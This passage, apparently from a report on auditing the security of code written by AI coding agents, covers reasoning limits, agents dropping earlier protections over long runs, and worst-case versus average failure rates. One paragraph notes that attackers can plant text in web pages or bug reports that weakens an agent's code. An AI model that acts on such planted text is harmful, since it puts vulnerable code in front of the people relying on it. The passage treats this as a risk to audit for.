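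A developer can also impose real time pressure by limiting how much the model may reason. Rawal and colleagues ran reasoning models on a low setting or with a limit of 4,000 tokens, so their results may already include some of the effect of this pressure. A developer could measure that effect directly by repeating the same tasks at several limits.

Long agent runs create another risk, because later edits can remove a protection that the agent wrote early on. If each edit has a 1% chance of removing the ownership check, the check will be gone after 50 edits about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An agent may also imitate insecure code it wrote earlier, much as agents imitate insecure neighbouring code.

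There is some early evidence of decline over longer conversations. On 50 expansion tasks, Rawal and colleagues found that o4-mini's correct-and-secure rate fell from 54% for a single request to 48% after three turns and 38% after ten, a total decline of eight tasks. They tested only the final code, so their results don't show when a protection disappeared. An audit of long runs should save the program after every change and repeat the exploit tests on each version. It should also place the same open choice early in some runs and late in others, to distinguish forgetting a protection from never writing it.

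The agent can reduce the risk by adding a test for each protection. If the project has a test in which a second user tries to download the file, that test will fail as soon as an edit removes the ownership check.

### Worst cases and averages

Tessa and colleagues argue that "security is a worst-case property". In their view, a model that writes safe code for polite, well-formed requests but fails when an attacker manipulates the prompt is not secure, and a good average score would give its users false confidence.

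This is clearly right for a finished program. Attackers choose the input, so a download endpoint that blocks 99% of attacks will eventually receive one from the other 1%. But most requests to a coding model come from people who want their program to work, rather than from attackers, and for those people the average failure rate is a good estimate of the risk. Requiring that no prompt lead to vulnerable code would also fail every current model, so it wouldn't distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 30% of the time.

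The argument is stronger for agents that read web pages, bug reports or other people's code. An attacker can plant text there, including any words that reliably weaken the model's code. An audit should report the worst result among the settings an outsider could influence, alongside the average, because a 2% average over ten settings might mean 2% in each, or 20% in one and none in the other nine.

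A model's average rate of vulnerable programs is also useful for judging a program that has passed its security tests. Suppose the tests catch 80% of vulnerable programs and pass every safe one. If 30% of the model's programs are vulnerable, then 6 vulnerable programs and 70 safe ones pass out of every 100, so about 8% of the programs that pass are vulnerable. If only 1% are vulnerable to begin with, the figure is about 0.2%. That may be good enough for a club's photo gallery, but a payment service would still need an expert review of the actual program, and a proof for the parts where someone can write down exactly what must never happen.
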